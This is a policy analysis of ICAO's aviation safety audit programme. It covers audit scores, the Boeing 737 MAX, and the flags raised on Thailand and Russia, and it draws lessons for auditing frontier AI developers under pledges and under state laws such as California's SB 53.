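ICAO previously assessed these programmes in separate exercises and graded how mature each programme was. It had completed seven of these exercises by the end of 2023. It has now gone back to marks of satisfactory and not satisfactory, for consistency with the rest of the audit. ICAO wants auditors to base the mark on how the programme performs, but two marks cannot distinguish a state that has barely started from one that has nearly finished.

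### Who the auditors are

At the end of 2024, ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster worldwide. Only 14 were qualified to audit accident investigation, compared with 29 for air navigation services. Thirty-four auditors were aged 60 or over, and two were under 40. ICAO explored bringing back retired auditors, but a survey identified only three who would retire between 2024 and 2026, and none was suitable.

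ICAO says its own staff cannot handle all the audit work, so it asks states to nominate and lend experts. Many auditors join for a single audit and then return to their usual jobs. States including Canada, China, France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United States have lent experts for longer periods. Candidates take an online course and an instructor-led course, then must pass an assessment during a real audit.

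By borrowing staff from national aviation authorities, ICAO gets auditors it can afford who have done the work they are judging. It can do this because almost every country already employs aviation inspectors. A new international auditor of AI regulators would have far fewer authorities to borrow from and would compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because a lent auditor may hesitate to be severe with a country whose experts could later audit the aviation authority that employs the auditor. The standard questions and the demand for evidence leave less room for favours, and ICAO reviews the team's work afterwards. ICAO reports 94% satisfaction among states that gave feedback on its activities in 2022–2024, but this is weak evidence that the marks are right, since a state may be satisfied with a lenient audit.

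## What the audits have found and whether they make flying safer

At the end of 2024, the average state satisfied ICAO's auditors on roughly two thirds of the questions that applied to it. ICAO gives the average score of 159 states as 68.67%, up from 62.47% in 2014. In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) put the average at 67.71% for the same date, possibly because it covers all 187 states ICAO has ever audited. The average probably fell in 2024, since ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2024) reported 69.47% for 2023.

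States' scores vary widely around this average. Of the 187 audited states, 54 score below 60%. ICAO (2025) counts 86 states at 75% or higher.

### Better laws, little more enforcement

The table shows how the global scores for the eight critical elements changed over the decade. The last two columns give the 2024 averages for two of ICAO's regions.

| Critical element | World 2014 (%) | World 2024 (%) | Change (points) | Western and Central Africa 2024 (%) | Europe and North Atlantic 2024 (%) |
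|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 | 58.4 | 82.8 |
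| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 | 35.7 | 70.5 |

Scores for the elements for setting up an oversight system (1 to 5) rose by an average of 9.6 points, and scores for those for using it (6 to 8) rose by an average of 3.7. The resolution of safety issues was the lowest-scoring element in 2024, and its score had hardly changed in ten years.

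A government needs to pass a law only once, and can copy it from another country, but it has to pay inspectors every year. ICAO calls the difficulty of getting enough staff the main obstacle to effective oversight. It found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation and accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because the industry pays more.

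Western and Central Africa scores within two points of Europe for legislation and slightly higher for regulations, but its score for resolving safety issues is about half of Europe's. Scores also vary widely within regions. Xinhua's *Zambia passes ICAO audit of aviation sector* (2024) gives a preliminary score of 73.48% for Zambia, against an average of 60.71% for Eastern and Southern Africa. Scores can fall in richer regions too. In the region covering North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the scores for five of the eight elements fell between 2014 and 2024, and the score for resolving safety issues fell by more than seven points.

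The surveillance score matters most for the recognition of airlines' certificates abroad. ICAO found that 45% of states have not fully set up a programme to check that all their airlines still comply with national rules, international standards and the terms of their certificates. About 40% have no working procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines, restrictions and suspensions, when an airline does not fix its problems in time. A state can fail these questions and still inspect some airlines, and the percentages count a state with two airlines the same as one with fifty. Even so, nearly half of the world's states supervise their airlines less closely than the Chicago Convention's system of mutual recognition assumes.

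ICAO found a similar gap in instrument flight procedures, the published paths that pilots follow when they cannot navigate by sight. States often require a review of each procedure at least every five years, but only 33% make sure the reviews take place. ICAO attributes the lapses to a lack of surveillance and enforcement.

Accident investigation is the weakest of the eight audit areas, at 56.1%. Only 44% of states have set up an independent investigation authority, and fewer than a quarter have a proper training programme for investigators. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, IATA also found that states had completed only 63% of accident investigations from 2019 to 2023 in line with Annex 13, ICAO's annex on the subject. The two figures measure different things, because IATA counted investigations while ICAO assessed laws, staff and procedures. But both suggest that states are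 weak at investigating accidents, which is some reason to trust ICAO's low score.

### Why a state's score can fall

ICAO compared the results of states that it audited more than once between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34 points. Across all 89 cases, it rose by an average of 4.94 points. ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit and that this indicates the programme has a positive effect.

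Fifty out of 89 is a weak tendency, and the recent results are worse. In 2022–2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, so the rises and falls nearly cancel out. Low scorers also have more room to rise than to fall, so some large gains among them would be likely even if the audits had no effect. For example, allAfrica's *Central Africa* reports that Angola scored about 46% in a 2017 audit and later reached 83.14%.

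In 47 of the 89 cases, the score moved up or down by at least 15 points. Some of this movement probably comes from the way ICAO measures, because although a government can transform or neglect its aviation authority in a decade, it seems unlikely that more than half of these states did.

A score can fall for several reasons. The authority may have got worse at its job, or it may not have changed while the number of standards grew. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) mentions some 9,500 international standards, and ICAO now manages over 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices. ICAO may also have changed the questions, its auditors may have become stricter, or the earlier score may have been too high.

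Recalculating old marks under a new set of questions usually changes a state's score only slightly. The United States scored 91.13% in 2007, and ICAO changed this to 90.9% in 2020 without a new audit. A recalculation can only reuse marks that auditors have already given, so if new questions are harder, or auditors now demand more evidence for the same question, the effect on a state's score will not appear until its next audit.

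New Zealand's latest result may be an example. ICAO gave the country a score of 70.05% in 2025, lower than in its previous audit. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) attributed the drop to a more systematic and consistent method, and said ICAO had stressed that the score did not indicate unsafe conditions. New Zealand had not had a full audit since 2006, so the method had had time to change. But the authority has an interest in playing down its own low score, and it reports that ICAO wants more resources, better training and inspections at defined intervals, none of which are measurement problems. If the new method is more consistent, the old scores were less reliable than they looked.

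Canada's fall from 95% to 65.1% has produced a similar dispute. Transport Canada's *International Civil Aviation Organization Audit 2023* (2024) points out that Canada was one of the first states to undergo a full audit under ICAO's revised method. ATAC, an association of Canadian airlines, blames the ministry, whose budget for safety oversight has not kept up with the growth in air travel over 20 years. ATAC cites press reports that Canada scored 23% on aircraft operations but 67% on both personnel licensing and air navigation. If those figures are right, the revised method can fully explain the fall only if it is far stricter about aircraft operations than about the other two areas. Transport Canada accepts that ICAO found gaps in its oversight processes and regulations.

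Neither side could point to a rise in deaths. Canadian airlines had nine accidents and no fatalities in 2024, according to Transport Canada. Barry Prentice, a transport specialist at the University of Manitoba, told The Canadian Press (2023) that the country's safety record "speaks for itself", with no major airline crash in decades. This record suggests that flying in Canada is safe, but it is weak evidence of good oversight, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that most countries have none in most years, whether or not their regulators are doing well. An airline with experienced staff and modern aircraft may also stay safe for years after its regulator has stopped checking properly.

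The scores are therefore a poor way to rank countries by how safe they are to fly in. Nigerian NewsDirect's *Tinubu hails Nigeria's record-breaking 91.45% aviation safety rating* (2026) reports a score 26 points above Canada's, but this does not show that Nigerian airlines have fewer accidents than Canadian ones.

### Do the audits prevent accidents?

Audits make flying safer only if they lead governments to supervise aviation better and better supervision leads to fewer accidents. The repeat audits provide only weak evidence for the first step. ICAO bases its own case mostly on accident trends after the programme began in 1999.

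ICAO projected how many fatal accidents there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from 1975–1999, by applying that rate to the actual volume of traffic. The projected number rises as traffic grows, while the actual number has fallen. Using the lowest earlier rate was cautious, since an average rate would have produced an even larger gap.

The weak point in ICAO's comparison is its assumption that the rate would have stopped falling in 1999 without the audits. Suppose, as a made-up example, that better engines, navigation and training had been cutting the rate by 4% a year and continued to do so. After 25 years the rate would be 64% lower even without audits. The comparison would still show a large gap, so it can't separate the effect of the audits from the effects of other changes.

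ICAO partly concedes this. In its report on 2022–2024, it also credits improvements in technology, other oversight measures and growing concern about safety, and in its Assembly paper it attributes the fall in accidents to several initiatives by states, ICAO and the aviation community. The six member states that ICAO has never audited (Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen) are not a useful comparison group, because they are either very small or have suffered years of conflict.

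Evidence on the second step is better. In an earlier report, quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, ICAO said that states' scores correlated with accident rates. Researchers outside ICAO have found the same relationship. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), a master's thesis at Purdue University, compared ICAO's then 191 member states and found that those that complied more fully with the standards had lower fatality rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

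Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, also found a relationship between compliance and fatalities. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, such as deaths in air crashes. Most countries have none, but a single accident can kill hundreds of people. They also found that fatality rates were associated with a country's GDP and population.

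In the thesis, the relationship between compliance and deaths held regardless of wealth. This addresses the obvious alternative explanation, that rich countries can afford both good inspectors and new aircraft. Other explanations are harder to exclude. A government that takes safety seriously will probably have a better regulator, better airports and better-run airlines, so a comparison between countries can't show how much of the difference in deaths is due to the regulator. The relationship also doesn't show that the audits produced the compliance.

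A stronger test would follow the same states over time and compare those ICAO has recently audited with similar states still waiting for an audit. If audits work, accident rates should fall more in the recently audited states. This would be difficult to detect because accidents are rare. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives a rate of roughly one accident per 760,000 flights for 2025, when airlines operated almost 39 million flights. That is about 51 accidents worldwide, so at least 140 of ICAO's 193 member states had none. Researchers would need many years of data or would need to study less serious incidents, which weak authorities are the least likely to record.

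Good oversight probably prevents accidents, and audits probably help some governments improve their oversight. But the evidence does not show how much the audits improve safety. An international auditor of AI regulation would find it even harder to show that its audits work, because AI has no accident record as long as aviation's to compare audit scores with.

### Working to the questions

A score can also rise because an authority has learned how to answer the audit questions. National guidance on air navigation that mirrors ICAO's protocol questions usually does not make clear what type of result an inspector should obtain or how to file the completed checklist.

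An ICAO auditor might reasonably ask a government, for example, whether it makes sure that instrument flight procedures are reviewed. If the aviation authority copies the question into its own checklist, its inspector asks the company that designs the procedures whether it reviews them, and ticks a box. ICAO's question is about the government's supervision, so it is the wrong one to ask a company. A useful checklist would tell the inspector to pick several procedures, find out when each was last reviewed, and check that the design still meets the current criteria.

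Excluding legislation and organisation, air navigation also had the largest rise in audit score between 2014 and 2024, up 9.5 points to 66.4%. Some of this is surely real improvement, but part may reflect better-prepared paperwork, since ICAO found copied questions in the same area. 46% of states still have no comprehensive surveillance programme for air navigation services, and 49% lack effective authority to make providers fix safety problems.

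Wealthy states also prepare for the questions. American officials began preparing in January 2023 for their July 2024 audit. According to their presentation on ICAO's website, they held mock audits with FAA staff qualified as ICAO auditors, made training videos for the people who would face questions, and asked other states about their recent audits. They also looked for weak points in the American system and acted on them before the auditors came, and they updated the list of American differences from ICAO's standards.

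That last part is what an audit is supposed to achieve, and it happened before the auditors had scored anything. The videos and rehearsals probably raised the score more than they improved safety. An authority that cannot spare people for 18 months of preparation may supervise its airlines just as well and still score lower.

The Americans also complained that the auditors did not coordinate what they were looking for, and that there was nowhere to take a disagreement about consistency during the visit. As the audited party, the Americans had an interest in saying this, but their complaints fit with the large swings between one audit and the next.

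### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2008 ICAO published its audit of the United States. The country scored 91, compared with a world average of 56, and Robert Sturgell, the acting head of the FAA, said that the audit "validates our systems approach to safety". The United States still had that score in March 2017, when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

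In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Official reviews found failures at Boeing and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

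Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing. In 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about it. A House committee concluded the same year that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight.

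ICAO's score did not reveal this, partly because it was ten years old. The FAA lets some companies do certification work on its behalf, and it gave Boeing this authority in its current form in 2009, two years after ICAO's visit. So the auditors had never examined the arrangement under which Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the MAX.

A more recent audit would probably have missed MCAS as well. In 2024 ICAO's team of 12 had nine working days to cover 790 questions, or about seven per auditor per day. The American system they were examining had 5,692 air operators, 1,420 approved manufacturers and 74 organisations with authority to act for the FAA. Auditors with that workload can read the procedure for approving an aircraft design and sample some files to see whether the FAA followed it, but they don't have time to redo the safety analysis of a single piece of software.

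Even if the auditors had happened to pick the file on the MAX, it might have looked in order. They work from the authority's records, which could not contain what Boeing had not submitted. An authority with a sound procedure, qualified engineers and a complete file can still approve a dangerous design if the file is wrong.

The delegation of work to Boeing, by contrast, was a weakness of the system rather than a single bad decision. The surveillance element explicitly includes supervising people who perform oversight on the authority's behalf, and ICAO reports that somewhat under half of states have no effective process for this in airworthiness. If auditors had visited the FAA in, say, 2015, they might have noticed that it was not involved closely enough in Boeing's work, but they would still not have known about MCAS.

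The 2024 audit took place while the FAA was again under scrutiny over Boeing, and also over a shortage of air traffic controllers and a rise in near-collisions at airports. It produced no significant safety concern, according to an internal FAA meeting that The Air Current reviewed. The experts who found the fault in the MAX's approval had re-examined the technical case for that one aircraft, with access to the manufacturer's documents. The equivalent in AI would be to re-examine a developer's decision to release one model, including any changes made after the safety tests.

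## What happens to a state that does badly

ICAO cannot fine a state, ground its airlines or withdraw their certificates. If a state breaks the Chicago Convention, ICAO's Council can report the breach to the other member states, and then to the Assembly if the state does not correct it within a reasonable time. The Council agreed in 1999 to consider even this step only where "important considerations are at issue", according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022).

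A poor audit result matters because of how governments and airlines respond to it. Governments decide which foreign airlines may land in their countries, and airlines choose which other airlines to work with. They can consider ICAO's results only if they can see them, and at first few governments and airlines could.

### How the audits became mandatory and public

Delegates to ICAO's 1992 Assembly discussed how some governments seemed unable to oversee aviation safety, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, an online reference article. The FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities the same year. ICAO's assessments began in 1996, but they were voluntary and largely confidential, so they put little pressure on a government that was neglecting its duties.

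States agreed to a system of audits in 1997 (Donoghue, 2010, *A New Approach*). An Assembly resolution made the audits mandatory. The first audits, in 1999, covered licensing, operations and airworthiness, the three subjects on which the FAA also rates foreign authorities.

The public learned the results more gradually. After the first round of audits, 162 states let ICAO publish a summary, and 75 of these were full summaries. In March 2006 the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed that every state would have to publish something from the next round. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that they disagreed about how much, and settled on letting each state choose between the final report and a one-page chart. The first 14 reports averaged 152 pages, whereas the chart gave only a whole number from 1 to 10 for each critical element. By mid-2008, 61 states had chosen the chart alone and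 15 the report. Australia, France and the United Kingdom chose the chart, although all three had published full summaries in the previous round.

Anyone can now look up a state's score in each audit area and compare it with the global average, using the online viewer at ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. Other governments can also read the findings behind the scores. ICAO shares less from its separate audits of aviation security. It releases two charts for each audited state, and only to member states, according to its *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*.

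A low published score has no automatic consequence. Micronesia scored 0.93% for aerodromes in a December 2010 audit and still had that score in April 2026 (ICAO, 2026). Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs ICAO's audit programme, sees a need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any, according to the programme's newsletter, *Insight* (Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues, 2026).

### The significant safety concern

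ICAO's strongest public warning is the significant safety concern. ICAO issues one when a state lets the holder of an authorisation use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might let an airline carry passengers abroad although the airline never qualified for its certificate. A low score does not by itself mean that a state has a significant safety concern, and a state can have one despite a respectable score.

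The concern can arise from an audit, a validation mission or a mandatory information request, so ICAO does not have to visit the country first. On 26 May 2022, an ICAO committee concluded that ICAO should confirm the concern about Russia if Russia had not resolved the problem by 15 June. On that day ICAO notified Russia and all other member states. Russia then had another 90 days before ICAO put a red flag beside its name on the public website, which gave foreign governments three months to act before ICAO warned the public.

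Governments receive the full technical details, while the public gets a standard description that has not changed since 2012. ICAO says a red flag does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency, and it refers travellers to national or regional authorities for advice on specific airlines.

To have the flag removed, a state must show that it has fixed the problem, and ICAO normally sends a validation mission to check. ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported that Zimbabwe had resolved a concern about its air navigation services.

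### Ratings, bans and technical help

The FAA sends its own assessors to judge foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards, and puts them into two categories. Like ICAO, it judges the authority rather than individual airlines. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American airlines, according to FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). Code-sharing lets an airline sell seats on a partner's flights as its own. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start or expand services to the United States, either directly or through a code-share.

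Large aviation markets can also end up in Category 2. Airways reported that the countries the FAA rated below ICAO's standards on 21 April 2022 included Mexico, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand and Russia. Dominica, which ICAO had never audited, was also on the list as a member of an Eastern Caribbean aviation authority, so a poor FAA rating does not always depend on an ICAO audit.

The European Union can ban a single airline from its airspace, or every airline that a particular authority has certified. Under Regulation 2111/2005, which created its air safety list, the EU considers ICAO's audit results, inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, and the willingness of the airline and its authority to correct problems. A well-run airline from a badly supervised country may therefore keep its access to Europe, whereas a US Category 2 rating restricts all of a country's airlines.

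Airlines and insurers can add to the pressure. American airlines cannot add new code-shares with a foreign airline under a Category 2 rating, which makes it less useful as a partner. Insurers could charge more to cover airlines from a flagged state, but its government may be able to find a domestic insurer. Russia's transport minister told legislators in 2022 that a Russian company was insuring the leased aircraft that Russia had refused to return.

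Weak authorities can also get help. Small states can delegate some inspections to a regional safety oversight organisation, such as the Pacific Aviation Safety Office. The states remain responsible for the results, and ICAO warns that they still need enough staff to deal with the organisation and use the information it provides. ICAO has begun to assess these organisations too, but the assessments are voluntary and the organisations pay for them. Advisers who help a state can use ICAO's findings as a list of problems and work out with the authority how to fix them.

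Some states pay for ICAO to check their progress. Angola and South Africa asked for validation missions in 2026 at their own expense, which suggests that they think a better result is worth paying for.

### Thailand from 2015

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the government supervised its airlines. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that the aviation authority did not correct them adequately, and on 18 June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name to mark a significant safety concern. Of the 572 findings against the country, 33 related to that concern, mainly because of how the authority certified airlines. The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 later that year.

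The flag seriously held back newer Thai airlines' expansion to Japan and South Korea, according to an analyst in Bangkok Post's *Prayut*. The American downgrade did less immediate damage because Thai Airways had dropped its loss-making flights to the United States shortly before, ch-aviation noted. But the downgrade did stop Thai airlines from starting new flights there.

In October 2015 the Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). All airlines flying abroad had to reapply for their certificates under a new system. The technical cooperation arm of Britain's aviation authority began helping CAAT in April 2016, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017), and experts from France, Japan and the European Union also contributed. By mid-2017, CAAT had recertified five airlines,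 which together flew about 77% of Thai airlines' international routes. It had recertified 11 by the time ICAO removed the red flag.

An ICAO team visited Thailand on 20–27 September 2017 to verify the changes and went to two of the recertified airlines. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017), and shares in Thai airlines rose.

But CAAT reported that 463 of the 572 findings were still open after the visit. In more than two years, Thailand had resolved the 33 findings behind the flag and only about 76 others. The government had good reason to begin with the most dangerous problems, but these were also the ones costing its airlines business.

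The FAA did not raise Thailand's rating until seven and a half years after ICAO had lifted its flag. It began a reassessment in November 2024, made 36 findings of its own, and returned Thailand to Category 1 in April 2025, according to CAAT. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) suggested that the upgrade could also help Thai airlines in countries such as South Korea that appear to follow the American rating.

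Thailand seems to have kept improving after ICAO removed the flag. ICAO audited it again in August and September 2025, and its score for aerodromes is now 84.62%, compared with a global average of 65.30%. The two years of pressure cannot explain all of this improvement, but they left Thailand with a new regulator and airlines that had proved they qualified for their certificates.

### Russia from 2022

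Russia had a better audit record than Thailand. It had scored 80.69% in its last ICAO audit, in 2014–2015, with no significant safety concern. The later dispute was about who was responsible for the safety of hundreds of leased aircraft.

Irish leasing companies owned 515 of the aircraft that Russian airlines flew. These aircraft were worth about $10 billion and were registered in Ireland and Bermuda. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft can be validly registered in only one state, and that state issues its certificate of airworthiness or validates one issued by another state. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the leasing companies wanted their aircraft back, and Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of those on its register.

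On 19 March the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which let airlines put these aircraft on the Russian register without proof that the other state had removed them. The transport minister told legislators that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft and would not return them, because otherwise "Russia would remain without aviation". Two states now had the same aircraft on their registers. Bermuda no longer vouched for the condition of the aircraft on its register, and other countries had no reason under the Convention to accept a Russian certificate instead.

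On 18 March, ICAO told all member states which aircraft might be flying abroad with suspended certificates. On 28 March, it asked Russia how it made sure that aircraft had left their old registers. Russia did not provide the evidence, and ICAO confirmed the significant safety concern on 15 June. A week later, the Council found by majority that Russia had broken the Convention and referred the matter to the Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it.

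Some countries still let the aircraft in. Ural Airlines flew to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan that spring in aircraft whose certificates Bermuda had suspended, and on 6 June Aeroflot flew another such aircraft from Sri Lanka to Moscow. These governments had access to ICAO's information and could have refused the flights.

In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (July 2025), Russia asked the Assembly to withdraw the resolution. It called the SSC political and complained that ICAO had issued it without an audit in Russia. It also said that thousands of its aircraft are registered only in Russia, and that its accident rate in 2020–2024 was 1.6 per million departures, below the average of 2.0 for ICAO's member states.

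Russia's complaint about the missing audit is weak. ICAO needed to know whether other states had taken the aircraft off their registers, and a visit to Russia would not have changed the answer. Russia has a better case when it objects that the public flag covers airworthiness in general, even though the problem concerns only part of its fleet. Politics clearly played a role, since the leasing companies would hardly have demanded so many aircraft back without the war and the sanctions. But the double registration was still a breach, and a Russian decree had authorised it.

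Russia had little left to lose from ICAO's flag. The FAA had rated the country below ICAO's standards by April 2022, and Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war. Vesti.az's *Росавиация* (2026) reports that when journalists asked the head of Russia's aviation regulator in September 2026 whether ICAO could close the country's airspace, he replied that it could only make recommendations. The same limit applies to ICAO's power over registration.

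### Putting off the audit

A state can also put off a bad result by delaying the audit. ICAO's Assembly has urged states to accept their audit dates unless they have compelling reasons not to, but ICAO cannot force a state to admit its auditors. In 2025, states postponed seven of the 26 audits and validation missions on ICAO's list, compared with ten in the previous three years combined.

The seven included Canada, whose validation mission moved from December 2025 to December 2026. Bahrain postponed its 2025 audit to the summer of 2026 and then postponed it again. When a state postpones, ICAO loses the slot, and other governments have to rely on old results for longer. A postponement does not prove that the state has something to hide, however. Canada's mission, for instance, could have raised its score.

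By the end of 2024, ICAO had not yet audited six states. This is a smaller gap, because the other states are responsible for overseeing 99% of international air traffic.

### When the audits have force

Thailand reformed because its airlines wanted to fly to countries whose governments took the findings seriously. It could also satisfy ICAO through steps within its power, such as hiring inspectors and recertifying airlines, and foreign experts were willing to help. Russia would have had to give up a large part of its fleet, and even then its airlines would not have got back into Western markets while the war continued. Two cases can't show exactly how much each condition matters, but access to foreign markets is probably the most important, because without it Thailand would have had much less reason to hurry.

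The global scores fit this explanation. At the end of 2024, states averaged 74.5% for personnel licensing, 71.9% for aircraft operations and 82.5% for airworthiness, the three areas that the FAA also assesses. They averaged less than 67% for air navigation, aerodromes and accident investigation, where a failure does not directly threaten a state's American rating. ICAO offers another explanation, which may also be true. It has audited the first three areas since 1999 and the others only since 2005.

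Most findings don't threaten airlines' access to foreign markets, and states resolve them slowly. In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to Peytchev and colleagues. Some of the gap exists because ICAO has limited capacity to verify that problems have been fixed. But a government with a small budget will usually deal first with the findings that could keep its airlines out of other countries. An auditor of AI regulation would need to back its findings with a similar threat.

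## What AI developers have promised and how far they comply

ICAO's auditors measure every state against the same annexes. An auditor of a frontier AI developer in December 2026 would first have to choose from at least eight standards that could apply. Most of them let the developer decide exactly what it must do.

| Standard | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | How specific is it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
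| Safety frameworks | Each developer | Not by themselves, but California makes large developers follow the framework they publish under its law | Varies; most thresholds are in words, not numbers | Mostly the developer |
| White House commitments (2023) | The US government and the companies | No | Eight broad promises | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and the companies | No | Require a framework but leave most of its content to the company | Nobody |
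| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind it binds | Detailed on process; developers set their own risk levels | The Commission's AI Office |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Two international standards bodies | No, unless a contract requires it | Detailed on management; no capability thresholds | Certification bodies that the company pays |
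| California's SB 53 (2025) | State legislature | Yes, since January 2026 | Lists topics; the developer fills them in | Attorney general, without routine audits |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | State legislature | From January 2027 | Much like California's | Attorney general, without routine audits |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | State legislature | From January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Much like California's | Independent auditors every year, and the attorney general |

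### From pledges to laws

The two sets of pledges are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights. Apple joined in 2024. That year 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither set included inspections or penalties. Their main lasting effect is the safety framework, which the Seoul signatories promised to publish and which lawmakers have since written into statutes.

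ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to an ordinary industrial standard. An organisation that follows it must have a policy on AI, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. It can pay an accredited body to certify that it meets the standard. The same standard applies to a bank that uses a chatbot, so a certificate shows that a developer has a system for managing risk, but not that it tested its latest model for the ability to help make a biological weapon.

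Developers of the most capable models that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a framework that meets a list of criteria. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every such developer, and those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Act as adopted let the Commission begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

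California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms, but only California's is in force. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that the three laws are similar. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for addressing catastrophic risk, publish a report before they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In New York and Illinois, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

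California's law is most useful to a compliance auditor because it makes a company's own framework enforceable. The fine for breaking the framework can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state cannot easily clear up such questions by regulation. Legislators removed a provision in earlier drafts that let the attorney general make rules on the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

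*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but SB 53's history supports its objection. In July 2025 California's legislators added a duty for developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed it. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one, so the first compulsory audits will start in 2028.

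California may yet follow by requiring audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer laws, one that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and one that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft, by 16 November, recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

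Courts could also strike down all three laws. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and KPMG (2026) says it is unclear which will survive. Bills to create a federal regulator have been introduced in Congress, but none has passed.

Fines for broken promises make precise promises riskier for developers than vague ones. A developer that writes "we will test every model for six weeks" breaks the law if it stops after five, while one that writes "we will test as appropriate" would rarely break it.

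### How outsiders have scored the developers

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of compliance. It splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each against what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

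Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. No company met all three, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme.

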